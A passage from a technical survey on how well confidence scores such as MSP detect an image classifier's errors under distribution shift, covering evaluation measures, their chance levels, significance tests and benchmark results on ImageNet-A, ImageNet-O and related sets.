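where A_gh is the probability that a right answer from g scores above a wrong one from h. A detector can have the higher A_gh whenever g and h are the same group and still lose through the pairs that cross groups. Checking each group separately therefore does not settle the matter. Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that checking every mixture of two groups, or of any number short of all of them, does not settle it either. A detector could win all of those mixtures and lose when all the groups are present.

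To see how often this happens in practice, the researchers ran a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images with the 15 types of corruption from ImageNet-C, each at three strengths. The error rate ranged from 24.7% for slight brightness changes to 93.0% for severe impulse noise. They compared four scores: MSP, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, the gap between the top two logits, and the energy score, which combines all the logits. Comparing all six pairs of scores at each strength gave 18 comparisons. For each one, they picked the better score on 316 of the images and checked that choice on 342 others.

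They first grouped the corruptions into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, the winner was ahead in every family, and all 15 stayed ahead on the new images for every possible mixture of families. In each of the other three, some mixture reversed the result.

With the 15 corruption types as separate groups, the winner led in every type in 14 comparisons. Movahhedrad and colleagues could guarantee that 10 of these winners stayed ahead for all mixtures of the types, but could not settle three. The other comparison, between the top-two logit gap and the energy score at the highest corruption strength, reversed by at least 0.05 AUROC for some mixture. Of the four comparisons whose winner did not lead in every type, three also reversed and one stayed unsettled.

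In this experiment, a detector that won in every group usually stayed ahead when the groups were mixed. The evidence covers one classifier, four closely related scores and computer-made corruptions, and the study did not test ImageNet-A. Reversals were more common in a second experiment, on 35 uncertainty scores for a language model's answers to four sets of questions. Of 239 comparisons in which one score won on every set, 66 reversed under some mixture of the sets. All 66 reversals disappeared after the researchers adjusted each score to have the same spread of values on every set, which suggests that differences in scale between the sets caused them.

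Averaging separate AUROCs avoids comparing images from different groups, but it can hide poor performance on ImageNet-A. Shin and Kim's main summary averages 77 tests, of which 75 come from ImageNet-C and one each from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. With ResNet-50, MSP has an average AUROC of 0.839 but scores 0.554 on ImageNet-A.

### A common protocol

Jaeger and colleagues proposed a single protocol in 2022 because separate research communities were testing detectors on different tasks with different measures. The protocol requires researchers to test how well a detector distinguishes the classifier's wrong answers from its right ones, to cover a range of realistic shifts, and to use one measure that accounts for any effect of the detector on the classifier.

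The last requirement matters because some detectors involve retraining the classifier, which changes the set of mistakes to find. Suppose a classifier gets six of nine pictures right. The right answers have MSPs of 0.95, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.55, and the wrong ones have 0.90, 0.69 and 0.40. The AUROC is 12/18, or 0.67. After retraining, the classifier also gets the three pictures at 0.85 wrong, each now with an MSP of 0.10. Accuracy falls from 67% to 33%, but the AUROC rises to 15/18, or 0.83, because the new mistakes are easy to detect.

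Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all acceptance rates, so lower is better. In this example, accepting one answer at a time from the highest MSP down gives an AURC of 0.26 before retraining and 0.46 after it, which correctly shows that the retrained system is worse.

The protocol also keeps the classifier's architecture and training procedure the same across detectors as far as possible. When the test measures how well a detector finds images of unknown classes, such as those in ImageNet-O, the protocol excludes the classifier's mistakes on known classes so that they don't affect the result.

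Using this protocol, Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors from all the communities on six datasets, including wildlife-camera photographs and medical images. The shifts included corruptions, new subtypes of known classes and new classes. None of the published methods beat softmax confidence across all the tests. Plain MSP, or MSP averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. Out-of-distribution methods performed best mainly on images from entirely different collections.

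The choice of measure can change which detector ranks higher. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, and the original ConfidNet paper reported a better AUROC than averaged MSP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that advantage. But the training behind averaged MSP also made the classifier more accurate, and averaged MSP had a better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073 on CIFAR-100.

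The 2022 benchmark did not include ImageNet-A. Shin and Kim extended the approach to it, still judging detectors' scores by whether the classifier's answers were right or wrong, and comparing all detectors on the same frozen classifier. They changed the main measure to e-AURC, which is AURC minus the best AURC possible at the classifier's accuracy. The change makes sense on ImageNet-A, where accuracy largely determines plain AURC. At 2% accuracy, even a perfect detector has an AURC of about 0.9, where 1 is the worst. e-AURC would be less suitable for detectors that retrain the classifier, because it does not directly penalise them for lowering accuracy.

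Shin and Kim also report AUGRC, the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over acceptance rates. A group that included three of the 2022 protocol's four authors proposed this measure in 2024.

The main finding has largely held for detectors used alone. Shin and Kim tested 18 existing alternatives to MSP. On the three backbones they highlight, MSP had a better average e-AURC than all the alternatives except some that add a second signal to the softmax score.

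## What random guessing would score

The chance level of a measure is the value it gives to a score that carries no information about whether the classifier is correct. For AUROC, it is always 0.5. For most other measures, it depends on the classifier's accuracy, which ranges from almost zero to above 90% on ImageNet-A, so the same figure can be a good result for one classifier and chance for another. Hendrycks and Gimpel print the chance level next to each of their results, which lets readers compare the two.

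### One ranking, several measures

Let a be the classifier's accuracy and r = 1 − a its error rate. If the detector's scores are random, the accepted answers are a random sample of all answers, so the fraction that are wrong is about r at any threshold. Most chance levels follow from this.

The six predictions from the AUROC example can also illustrate the other measures. Ranked from highest to lowest MSP, they are right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong.

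The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) has two versions. AUPR for errors treats errors as the positive cases. The tester flags answers one at a time, starting from the lowest score. Recall is the share of all errors flagged so far, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are errors. Testers usually approximate the area by average precision, the mean of the precision values at each error. In the example these are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so the AUPR for errors is 0.76. AUPR for right answers treats right answers as the positive cases and starts from the highest score. A perfect detector scores 1 on either version. With random scores, precision stays close to the share of positive cases along the whole curve, so the chance level is r for errors and a for right answers.

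FPR95 is the share of wrong answers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers. Lower is better, and a perfect detector scores 0%. With only three right answers, the threshold has to accept all of them to reach 95%. It then also accepts two of the three wrong answers, so FPR95 is 67%. A random score accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so chance is 95%.

AURC averages the error rate among accepted answers over all acceptance rates. After one, two and up to six accepted answers, the error rates in the example are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, which average 0.37. With random scores the error rate is about r throughout, so chance is r. Even a perfect detector doesn't reach zero, because it has to start accepting wrong answers once the right ones run out. If c is the share of answers accepted, its error rate is zero until c reaches a, and (c − a)/c after that.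 Averaging over all c gives

best AURC = r − a × ln(1/a)

e-AURC subtracts this best value, so a perfect detector scores 0. Chance for e-AURC is what remains when the best AURC is taken away from r:

chance e-AURC = a × ln(1/a)

AUGRC counts wrong accepted answers as a share of all cases, not just of the accepted ones. With random scores that share is c × r, which averages r/2. A formula for AUGRC in general comes from drawing two cases at random and using the second one's score as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first case is wrong and gets accepted. Both cases are wrong with probability r², and then the first outranks the second half the time. The first is wrong and the second right with probability a × r, and then the first gets in only if the pair is in the wrong order. So

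AUGRC = r²/2 + a × r × (1 − AUROC)

For a fixed classifier and test set, AUGRC ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does. AURC can rank them differently because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Among six answers ranked by confidence, an error in the most confident answer adds about 15 times as much to AURC as an error in the least confident, but only six times as much to AUGRC.

The table gives chance levels at three accuracies. Where the best possible value depends on accuracy, it is shown in brackets. The formulas assume a large test set, so they are only approximate for the six-answer example.

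| Measure | Better | Chance | Best | Chance at 2% accuracy | At 40% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Higher | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUPR for errors | Higher | r | 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| AUPR for right answers | Higher | a | 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| FPR95 | Lower | 95% | 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| AURC | Lower | r | r − a ln(1/a) | 0.98 (0.90) | 0.60 (0.23) | 0.20 (0.02) |
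| e-AURC | Lower | a ln(1/a) | 0 | 0.078 | 0.367 | 0.179 |
| AUGRC | Lower | r/2 | r²/2 | 0.490 (0.480) | 0.300 (0.180) | 0.100 (0.020) |

When the classifier's accuracy is 2%, the AUGRC of a perfect detector is only 0.01 better than that of random guessing. Rounding to two decimal places would therefore hide most differences between detectors at that accuracy.

### An AUPR of 0.96 can be worthless

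An AUPR for errors of 0.96 is no better than random guessing if the classifier gets 4% of the images right. A perfect detector would score only 0.04 higher.

The effect also appears on easier images. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.93 on CIFAR-10 to 0.87 on the harder CIFAR-100, while its AUPR for errors rose from 0.43 to 0.62. MSP ranked the answers less well on CIFAR-100, but errors were four times as common, which raised the AUPR of random guessing from 0.05 to 0.21. Jaeger and colleagues point out that AUPR for errors is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

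Hendrycks and Gimpel include AUPR because they consider AUROC less suitable when one group is much larger than the other. For a weak classifier on ImageNet-A, AUPR for right answers is the more useful version, because random guessing scores only 0.04 at 4% accuracy and a good detector can score far above that.

The detector's accuracy is similarly misleading, because a detector that rejects every answer is right 96% of the time when the classifier is right 4% of the time.

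In their original tests on ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the most confident answers against the share of images answered, and measured the area under the curve. This area equals 1 − AURC, so random confidence values would score the classifier's overall accuracy on average. A more accurate classifier can therefore score higher even if its confidence values are no better.

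### Comparing e-AURC across classifiers

Shin and Kim consider e-AURC comparable across backbones of differing accuracy. A perfect detector does score 0 at any accuracy, but the score for random guessing varies with the backbone's accuracy. It is 0.150 at 5% accuracy, peaks at 0.368 at about 37%, and falls to 0.179 at 80%.

On ImageNet-A, this makes the worse result look better. MSP has a worse AUROC with ResNet-50 (0.554) than with ViT-B/16 (0.684), but its e-AURC, where lower is better, is 0.130 with ResNet-50 and 0.236 with ViT-B/16. (Shin and Kim multiply the e-AURC values by 1,000 and print 129.8 and 235.7.)

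Two other detectors in the same experiment rank images almost randomly, so their e-AURC values approximate what guessing would score. With ResNet-50, ViM has an AUROC of 0.505 and an e-AURC of 0.134. With ViT-B/16, MDS++ has an AUROC of 0.493 and an e-AURC of 0.359. By the formula, these e-AURC values correspond to an accuracy of about 4% for ResNet-50 and somewhere between a quarter and a half for ViT-B/16. The second range is wide because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. Measured by e-AURC, MSP is about 3% better than a random ranking with ResNet-50 and about a third better with ViT-B/16.

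The same thing happens when one classifier is tested on two sets of images. The e-AURC of ResNet-50's MSP is nearly the same on ImageNet-A (0.130) and ImageNet-R (0.127), the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, but its AUROC is 0.554 on the first and 0.824 on the second. Judged by e-AURC alone, MSP would seem to work about equally well on both.

This doesn't undermine Shin and Kim's comparisons between detectors on one classifier and one set of images, since the classifier's accuracy is then the same for every detector. Their averages over 77 tests need more careful interpretation, because some tests can move the average more than others. Tests where the classifier is right about a third of the time can move it most, since they have the largest gap between perfect and random scores. If a detector fails badly on a test where the classifier is only 4% accurate, the average hardly changes.

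A simple fix is to divide e-AURC by a × ln(1/a), so that 0 is perfect and 1 is chance at any accuracy. If we estimate chance from the near-random detectors, MSP on ImageNet-A scores about 0.97 with ResNet-50 and 0.66 with ViT-B/16, which puts them in the right order. Reporting AUROC and accuracy beside e-AURC serves the same purpose.

### How far luck can move the result

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but any one set of them will land a little above or below. The standard deviation, usually called the standard error here, depends on the number of right answers R and wrong answers W. If there are no ties,

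standard error = √[(R + W + 1) / (12 × R × W)]

The retrained ResNet-50 gets 163 ImageNet-A images right and 7,337 wrong, which gives the AUROC of random guessing a standard error of 0.023. About 95% of random AUROCs fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5, so a single AUROC between 0.455 and 0.545 can't be distinguished from chance.

The precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. When right answers are rare, the formula comes close to 1/√(12R), so the thousands of wrong answers barely improve the precision.

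| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Smaller group | Standard error | 95% range for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 7 right | 0.109 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 2.17% | 163 right | 0.023 | 0.455 to 0.545 |
| 4% | 300 right | 0.017 | 0.467 to 0.533 |
| 40% | 3,000 right | 0.007 | 0.487 to 0.513 |
| 91.5% | 638 wrong | 0.012 | 0.477 to 0.523 |

The first row matches one of the ResNet-50 results described earlier. With seven right answers, even an AUROC of 0.70 could not be reliably distinguished from random guessing. A tester needs roughly 270 right answers, an accuracy of 3.6%, to have an 80% chance of recognising a true AUROC of 0.55 as better than random guessing.

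On ImageNet-A, the confidence of Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 is nearly useless for detecting errors, but it probably isn't completely random. If the model gets about 4% of the images right, its AUROC of 0.554 with MSP is about three standard errors above 0.5. MSP has no settings to tune, so nobody could have reached that figure by trying many versions.

When right answers are few, FPR95 is less precise than the usual formula suggests. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a study of out-of-distribution detection, give its standard error as √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the FPR95 and n is the number of images that the detector should reject. The formula works for them because they set the threshold on 48,365 ordinary photographs, so the threshold hardly varies. On ImageNet-A with 163 right answers, the threshold depends on the scores of the eight or nine lowest-scoring right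 answers. For random guessing, the formula would give a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, but the true figure is about 1.8 points, so a detector could easily get an FPR95 of 92% by luck.

### Two tests that need only a computer

Hendrycks and Gimpel checked their AUROCs against chance with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It counts the same pairs of right and wrong answers as AUROC, and the formula above gives its standard error. A permutation test does the same job without a formula, and it works for every measure in the table:

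1. Compute the measure on the real data.
2. Keep every score where it is, but shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the images.
3. Compute the measure again, and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. Count the shuffles whose result is at least as far from the average shuffled value as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,001.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the scores were unrelated to correctness. If 12 of 10,000 shuffles are that extreme, the p-value is 13/10,001, or about 0.0013. Shuffling preserves the accuracy and the ties, so the average of the shuffled values is also the chance level for that test set. For e-AURC, a tester can use this average instead of calculating the chance level from a formula.

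A bootstrap instead estimates how much the measured AUROC might change with another sample of images. The tester draws 7,500 images with replacement from the original 7,500, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each resample gives a new AUROC, and the middle 95% of a few thousand such values is a confidence interval. With the retrained ResNet-50, the number of right answers would vary between roughly 140 and 190 across resamples, and the interval takes that into account.

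To compare two detectors, the tester should compute both AUROCs on each bootstrap draw and take the difference. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet-A, the AUROC of CANARY, Shin and Kim's own detector, is only about 0.002 higher than that of MSP. That gap is far smaller than the standard error of either figure, but it may still be detectable, because most of CANARY's score comes from MSP and the two make largely the same mistakes. Only a paired bootstrap could show whether it is. Shin and Kim judge small differences against the variation between random seeds, which change how they split the validation set but don't account for chance in which photographs ended up in ImageNet-A.

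Both tests treat the images as independent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several frames of the same swimming alligator, which carry less information than the same number of unrelated images. If a set has many near-duplicates like these, the bootstrap should draw whole groups of them instead of single images. When nobody knows which images belong together, drawing whole classes is a cautious choice.

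Testing many detectors also produces flukes. Among 20 useless ones, on average one will score outside the 95% range. Dividing the usual 5% p-value cut-off by the number of detectors guards against this.

### Scores reliably below chance

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones, so the scores still carry information. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a score called RMDS++ has an AUROC of 0.365. At an accuracy of about 4%, that is eight standard errors below chance, which is too far for luck to explain.

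Choosing a score's direction after seeing which of the classifier's answers were right can inflate its AUROC. Multiplying a score with an AUROC of 0.365 by −1, for example, raises the AUROC to 0.635, higher than that of any of the 20 detectors Shin and Kim tested on this classifier and these images. A tester who always reports the better direction will never report less than 0.5. With 163 right answers, this practice raises the average AUROC of a random score from 0.5 to 0.518 and doubles its chance of exceeding 0.545.

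With RMDS++ the reversal is real, so this bias is a smaller problem than the flipped score's failure on other datasets. With the same ResNet-50, RMDS++ has an AUROC of 0.711 on ImageNet-R and 0.794 on ObjectNet, which flipping would turn into 0.289 and 0.206. Photographs in actual use don't come labelled with the benchmark they resemble, so there would be no way to tell when to flip the score.

A tester who suspects that a score ranks some kind of image in reverse can decide whether to flip its sign using one set of images, then check that choice on another. Even if the check succeeded on two halves of ImageNet-A, it would justify the flip only for images collected and filtered in the same way. Until such a check is done, the result for RMDS++ should be reported as 0.365.

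### ImageNet-O, where the baseline starts at chance

Published results on ImageNet-O fall both above and below chance. Hendrycks and colleagues mixed its 2,000 images, which should belong to no known class, with the 10,000 ordinary validation photographs of 200 ImageNet classes. The detector had to pick out the ImageNet-O images by their low MSP. The researchers measured AUPR with the ImageNet-O images as the positive cases, so chance is 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%. By a calculation like the one for AUROC, random scores would vary around that with a standard deviation of about 0.34 percentage points.

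The table shows results from the version of the paper published in 2021.

| Classifier and detector | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with a trained confidence branch | 14.34% |
| ResNet-50 first trained to recognise scenes, MSP | 14.88% |
| ResNet-18, MSP | 15.23% |
| ResNet-50, MSP | 16.20% |
| *Random scores* | *16.67%* |
| ResNet-152, MSP | 18.00% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, MSP | 21.86% |
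| Res2Net-152, MSP | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base, MSP | 24.8% |

The plain ResNet-50 scores within 1.5 standard deviations of chance. The confidence branch, an extra part of the network that learns to estimate how far to trust each answer, scores almost seven standard deviations below chance. A detector can score below chance here because ImageNet-O contains only images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, so any score that behaves much like that network's confidence will tend to rank them as familiar. DeiT-base is clearly better than chance, but its score is only about a tenth of the way from random to perfect.

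Changing the detector helped little. Using the highest logit instead of the highest probability changed AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8% with DenseNet-121 and from 20.5% to 20.6% with a large ResNeXt. Across more than ten models, using the highest logit was slightly worse. Training ResNet-50 to also recognise rotated images left its AUPR at 16.2%.

By 2026 the results look much better, though they use different measures. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each and reported FPR95 and AUROC. In this task, FPR95 is the share of ImageNet-O images that the detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. With the best detector for each classifier, ResNet-50 reached an FPR95 of 69.2% and an AUROC of 0.795. EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, reached 18.0% and 0.958, and the other six had FPR95s between 22.7% and 38.4%. Random guessing would score 95%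 and 0.5, so even ResNet-50 now does far better than chance.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the 2,000 images with 48,365 ordinary photographs instead of 10,000, so random guessing would have scored an AUPR of about 4%. They also picked the best of 21 detectors separately for each measure after seeing the results, which makes their figures somewhat optimistic.

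A more serious problem is that five of the eight classifiers, including EVA02-L, had trained on ImageNet-21K, whose images overlap with ImageNet-O's. ResNet-50 is the only one trained on ImageNet-1K alone, so its 69.2% is the fairest indication of how much detectors have improved, and it suggests a real but modest gain.

ImageNet-O is still especially hard for ResNet-50, the network used to select its images. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 13 other existing sets of out-of-distribution images. By FPR95, ImageNet-O is the second hardest of the 14 sets for ResNet-50 but in the middle for EVA02-L. The group's own new set, made up of 655 ImageNet validation photographs whose subjects turned out to belong to none of the 1,000 classes, is harder than all 14. EVA02-L accepts at least 65.0% of these photographs with any of the 21 detectors.

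Rozumnyi and colleagues tested another approach, using eight models that match images to text, including two versions of CLIP. When the score was the highest probability among the ImageNet class names, the average FPR95 on ImageNet-O was 60.8%. Adding a long list of names for things outside those classes, drawn from a dictionary database and a language model, lowered it to 47.6%. Adding the correct names of the ImageNet-O subjects lowered it to 19.0%. No real system would have those names in advance, but the result suggests that the models can tell most of these pictures from the known classes when the right names are on the list.

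Part of the remaining error comes from images that contain objects from known classes. Other researchers had sampled 400 images from ImageNet-O and removed all those with such objects, which left 309. On these, EVA02-L's best FPR95 fell from 18.0% to 12.3%. The standard error of the lower figure is about 1.9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

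## Results for detectors that read a finished classifier

Most error detectors are post-hoc, which means they compute a score from the probabilities, logits or features of a trained classifier. They don't change the classifier's answers, so differences in AUROC come only from how each detector ranks them. Shin and Kim compared 20 post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-A. None ranked ResNet-50's answers much better than chance, but several beat MSP on newer classifiers.

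### Scores from the logits

The simplest detectors need only the logits. The toy classifier labels the alligator picture "cliff", with logits of 3 for "cliff", 2 for "alligator" and 0.5 for "lynx".

| Score | Formula | Alligator picture |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest probability | 0.69 |
| Max logit | largest logit | 3 |
| Energy | ln(sum of exp(logit) over all classes) | 3.37 |
| Doctor | sum of the squared probabilities | 0.54 |
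| Logit margin | largest logit − second largest | 1 |

Detectors drop the minus sign from the original energy so that a higher score means more confidence. Doctor's published score is more complicated, but it ranks images in the same order as the sum of squares.

Energy and max logit depend on the overall level of the logits, but MSP depends only on the gaps between them. Adding 5 to all three logits would raise the max logit from 3 to 8 and the energy from 3.37 to 8.37, but the MSP would still be 0.69. The logarithm of MSP equals the max logit minus the energy, here 3 − 3.37 = −0.37.

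The overall level of the logits can help with out-of-distribution detection, because familiar images tend to produce larger logits, but it is less useful for finding errors. An image with logits of 10, 10 and 0 has a high energy of 10.7, but its MSP is only 0.5 because two classes tie for the highest logit.

Doctor accounts for how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. It scores probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 at 0.52, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at 0.44, while MSP is 0.6 for both. GEN, another detector of this type, uses a form of entropy that gives extra weight to small probabilities.

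Heng and Soh (2025) derive the ideal score in *Know When to Abstain*. Let p_c(x) be the density of image x among the images the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking images by p_c(x)/p_w(x) lets through the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers accepted. MSP gives the same ranking if it equals the true probability of being right for every image, and then no detector can beat it. A ResNet-50 that gets about 4% of ImageNet-A right would need an average MSP of about 0.04 on that dataset to meet this condition. When MSP doesn't meet it, another score could do better.

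### Scores that alter the features first

Activation-shaping methods change the features, recompute the logits and usually compute the energy from them. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed maximum, because unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few very large features that inflate the energy. The alligator picture has a texture feature of 2 and an outline feature of 1. A cap of 1.5 lowers the texture feature to 1.5 and the energy from 3.37 to 2.81.

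ASH sets the smallest features to zero, and some versions scale up the rest. In the toy example, it would delete the outline feature, the only one that favours "alligator" over "cliff". DICE keeps all the features but drops the weights that usually contribute least to each logit.

### Distances between features

Other detectors measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance (MDS) compares them with the average features of each class:

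score = largest value over all classes c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how much the features usually vary around the class averages. A deviation therefore counts for less on a feature that usually varies more. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 0.25 to the squared distance on a feature that usually varies by 4, and 16 on one that usually varies by 0.5.

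RMDS, a relative version of MDS, subtracts the distance to the average of all training images. MDS++ and RMDS++ first scale every feature vector to the same length. Deep kNN uses the distance to the k-th closest training image, whatever its class. ViM finds the main directions in which training features vary, measures how much of an image's features lies outside them, and combines this with the energy. NNGuide scales the energy by the image's similarity to its nearest training images.

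These methods mostly come from out-of-distribution detection. Two of them, MDS (the Mahalanobis score) and Deep kNN, ignore which class the classifier chose. If the features of an alligator image lie close to the alligator average but the classifier labels it "cliff", the Mahalanobis score is high even though the label is wrong.

TrustScore does use the classifier's answer. It divides the distance from the image's features to the nearest other class by their distance to the predicted class. If the features lie 4 units from the alligator class and 6 from the cliff class, the answer "cliff" scores 4/6, or 0.67. A score below 1 means some other class is closer than the predicted one.

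fDBD measures how far the features would have to move for the answer to change. The distance to the boundary with another class is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between the two rows of weights. For the alligator picture, this is 0.71 for the boundary with "alligator" and 2.24 for the one with "lynx", or 1.47 on average. fDBD then divides the average by the distance between the image's features and the average training features.

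### ImageNet-A across nine backbones

Shin and Kim used public checkpoints without further training. They ran all 20 detectors on five main backbones and on DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features without labels. They used three more vision transformers to compare model sizes and fine-tuning recipes. The test images were the 75 versions of ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and 16,825 ObjectNet photographs.

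The table shows the AUROC of MSP. The ObjectNet figures cover the main backbones only.

| Backbone | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% | 0.876 | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.554 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.7% | 0.848 | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.624 |
| ViT-S/16 | 81.4% | 0.876 | 0.820 | – | 0.656 |
| Swin-B | 85.3% | 0.861 | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.669 |
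| ViT-B/16 | 84.5% | 0.878 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.684 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 0.871 | 0.837 | 0.818 | 0.698 |
| ViT-L/16 | 85.8% | 0.884 | 0.833 | – | 0.724 |
| DINOv2 | 83.8% | 0.874 | 0.826 | – | 0.729 |

ResNet-50's MSP ranks answers about as well as the other backbones' MSP on ordinary photographs, renditions and ObjectNet, but it falls far behind them on ImageNet-A. A general weakness on unfamiliar photographs can't explain its drop from 0.810 on ObjectNet to 0.554 on ImageNet-A.

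The newer backbones also score much lower on ImageNet-A. DINOv2, the best of them, falls from 0.874 to 0.729, which is only "fair" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Zeng et al., 2025) reports a similar 0.725 with CLIP ViT-B/16.

The three ViT models share a training recipe, and their AUROC on ImageNet-A rises with size, from 0.656 to 0.684 to 0.724. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 score lowest, but they are also the only two models trained on ImageNet-1K alone, so the table can't show how much of their lower scores comes from their architecture.

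### Twenty detectors on ImageNet-A

The next table gives each detector's AUROC within ImageNet-A, with the best in each column in bold. SIRC and CANARY, in the last three rows, combine MSP with a second signal.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B4 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.554 | 0.624 | 0.669 | 0.684 | 0.698 | 0.729 |
| Max logit | 0.540 | 0.601 | 0.615 | 0.644 | 0.662 | 0.693 |
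| Energy | 0.517 | 0.542 | 0.539 | 0.614 | 0.621 | 0.673 |
| Doctor | 0.558 | 0.623 | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.696 | 0.728 |
| GEN | **0.568** | 0.621 | 0.639 | 0.650 | 0.670 | 0.690 |
| ASH | 0.563 | 0.461 | 0.559 | 0.525 | 0.634 | 0.595 |
| ReAct | 0.409 | 0.570 | 0.558 | 0.613 | 0.630 | 0.668 |
| DICE | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.595 | 0.567 | 0.638 |
| ViM | 0.505 | 0.584 | 0.622 | 0.594 | 0.639 | 0.571 |
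| Deep kNN | 0.464 | 0.605 | 0.633 | 0.481 | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| MDS | 0.411 | 0.573 | 0.641 | 0.468 | 0.664 | 0.613 |
| MDS++ | 0.377 | 0.472 | 0.543 | 0.493 | 0.618 | 0.647 |
| RMDS | 0.388 | 0.560 | 0.660 | 0.490 | 0.674 | 0.618 |
| RMDS++ | 0.365 | 0.443 | 0.529 | 0.491 | 0.612 | 0.638 |
| NNGuide | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.572 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.678 |
| fDBD | 0.552 | 0.637 | 0.677 | **0.699** | 0.716 | 0.723 |
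| TrustScore | 0.420 | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.678 | **0.734** | 0.733 |
| SIRC (feature size) | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.698 | **0.735** |
| SIRC (residual) | 0.554 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| CANARY | 0.556 | **0.640** | **0.680** | 0.687 | 0.712 | 0.731 |

GEN is the best of 20 detectors for ResNet-50, but it scores only 0.014 above MSP. Its lead may well be luck, because it was picked as the best of so many and the gap is smaller than the standard error of about 0.017 for random scores.

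Seven detectors fall below 0.5 on ResNet-50, and six of them use distances. For MDS, this means that correctly classified photographs tend to lie farther from the nearest class average than misclassified ones. TrustScore, at 0.420, is nearly five standard errors below chance. With ConvNeXt-B, TrustScore reaches 0.734 on the same photographs, the highest score of any detector. RMDS++ also improves, from 0.365 to 0.612, but stays well below MSP.

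TrustScore's success with ConvNeXt-B is limited to ImageNet-A. With that backbone, it ranks answers less well than MSP on ImageNet-R (0.829 against 0.837), ObjectNet (0.791 against 0.818) and all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions.

fDBD is a more consistent alternative on ImageNet-A. It beats MSP on four of the five main backbones, by 0.008 to 0.018, and roughly ties on ResNet-50. But in Shin and Kim's average over all 77 shifted tests, which mostly reflects corrupted images, MSP leads fDBD by 0.854 to 0.815 with ViT-B/16 and by 0.853 to 0.830 with ConvNeXt-B.

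MSP beats max logit, and max logit beats energy, on all six backbones. Heng and Soh found the same order with a different ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs. They used a normalised AURC, which divides e-AURC by its chance level so that 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. MSP scored 0.248, max logit 0.379 and energy 0.539.

The logit margin did better still, at 0.201. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposed it partly because it resists miscalibration. Dividing all logits by a temperature divides every margin by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. But on a mixture of ordinary photographs and sketches, Heng and Soh's ResNet-50 did worse with the margin (0.225) than with MSP (0.196). Shin and Kim's 20 detectors do not include the margin.

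### Telling a collapse from a method that never worked

A low AUROC on ImageNet-A counts as a collapse only if the detector works on the same classifier's predictions on other images. Shin and Kim report results for most detectors only on shifted images, so the comparison here uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet instead of ordinary photographs. The ImageNet-C column gives the range over four groups of corruptions.

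| Detector and backbone | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-50 | 0.828–0.852 | 0.824 | 0.810 | 0.554 |
| fDBD, ResNet-50 | 0.821–0.836 | 0.837 | 0.813 | 0.552 |
| TrustScore, ResNet-50 | 0.768–0.804 | 0.780 | 0.767 | 0.420 |
| RMDS++, ResNet-50 | 0.751–0.780 | 0.711 | 0.794 | 0.365 |
| ReAct, ResNet-50 | 0.238–0.251 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.409 |
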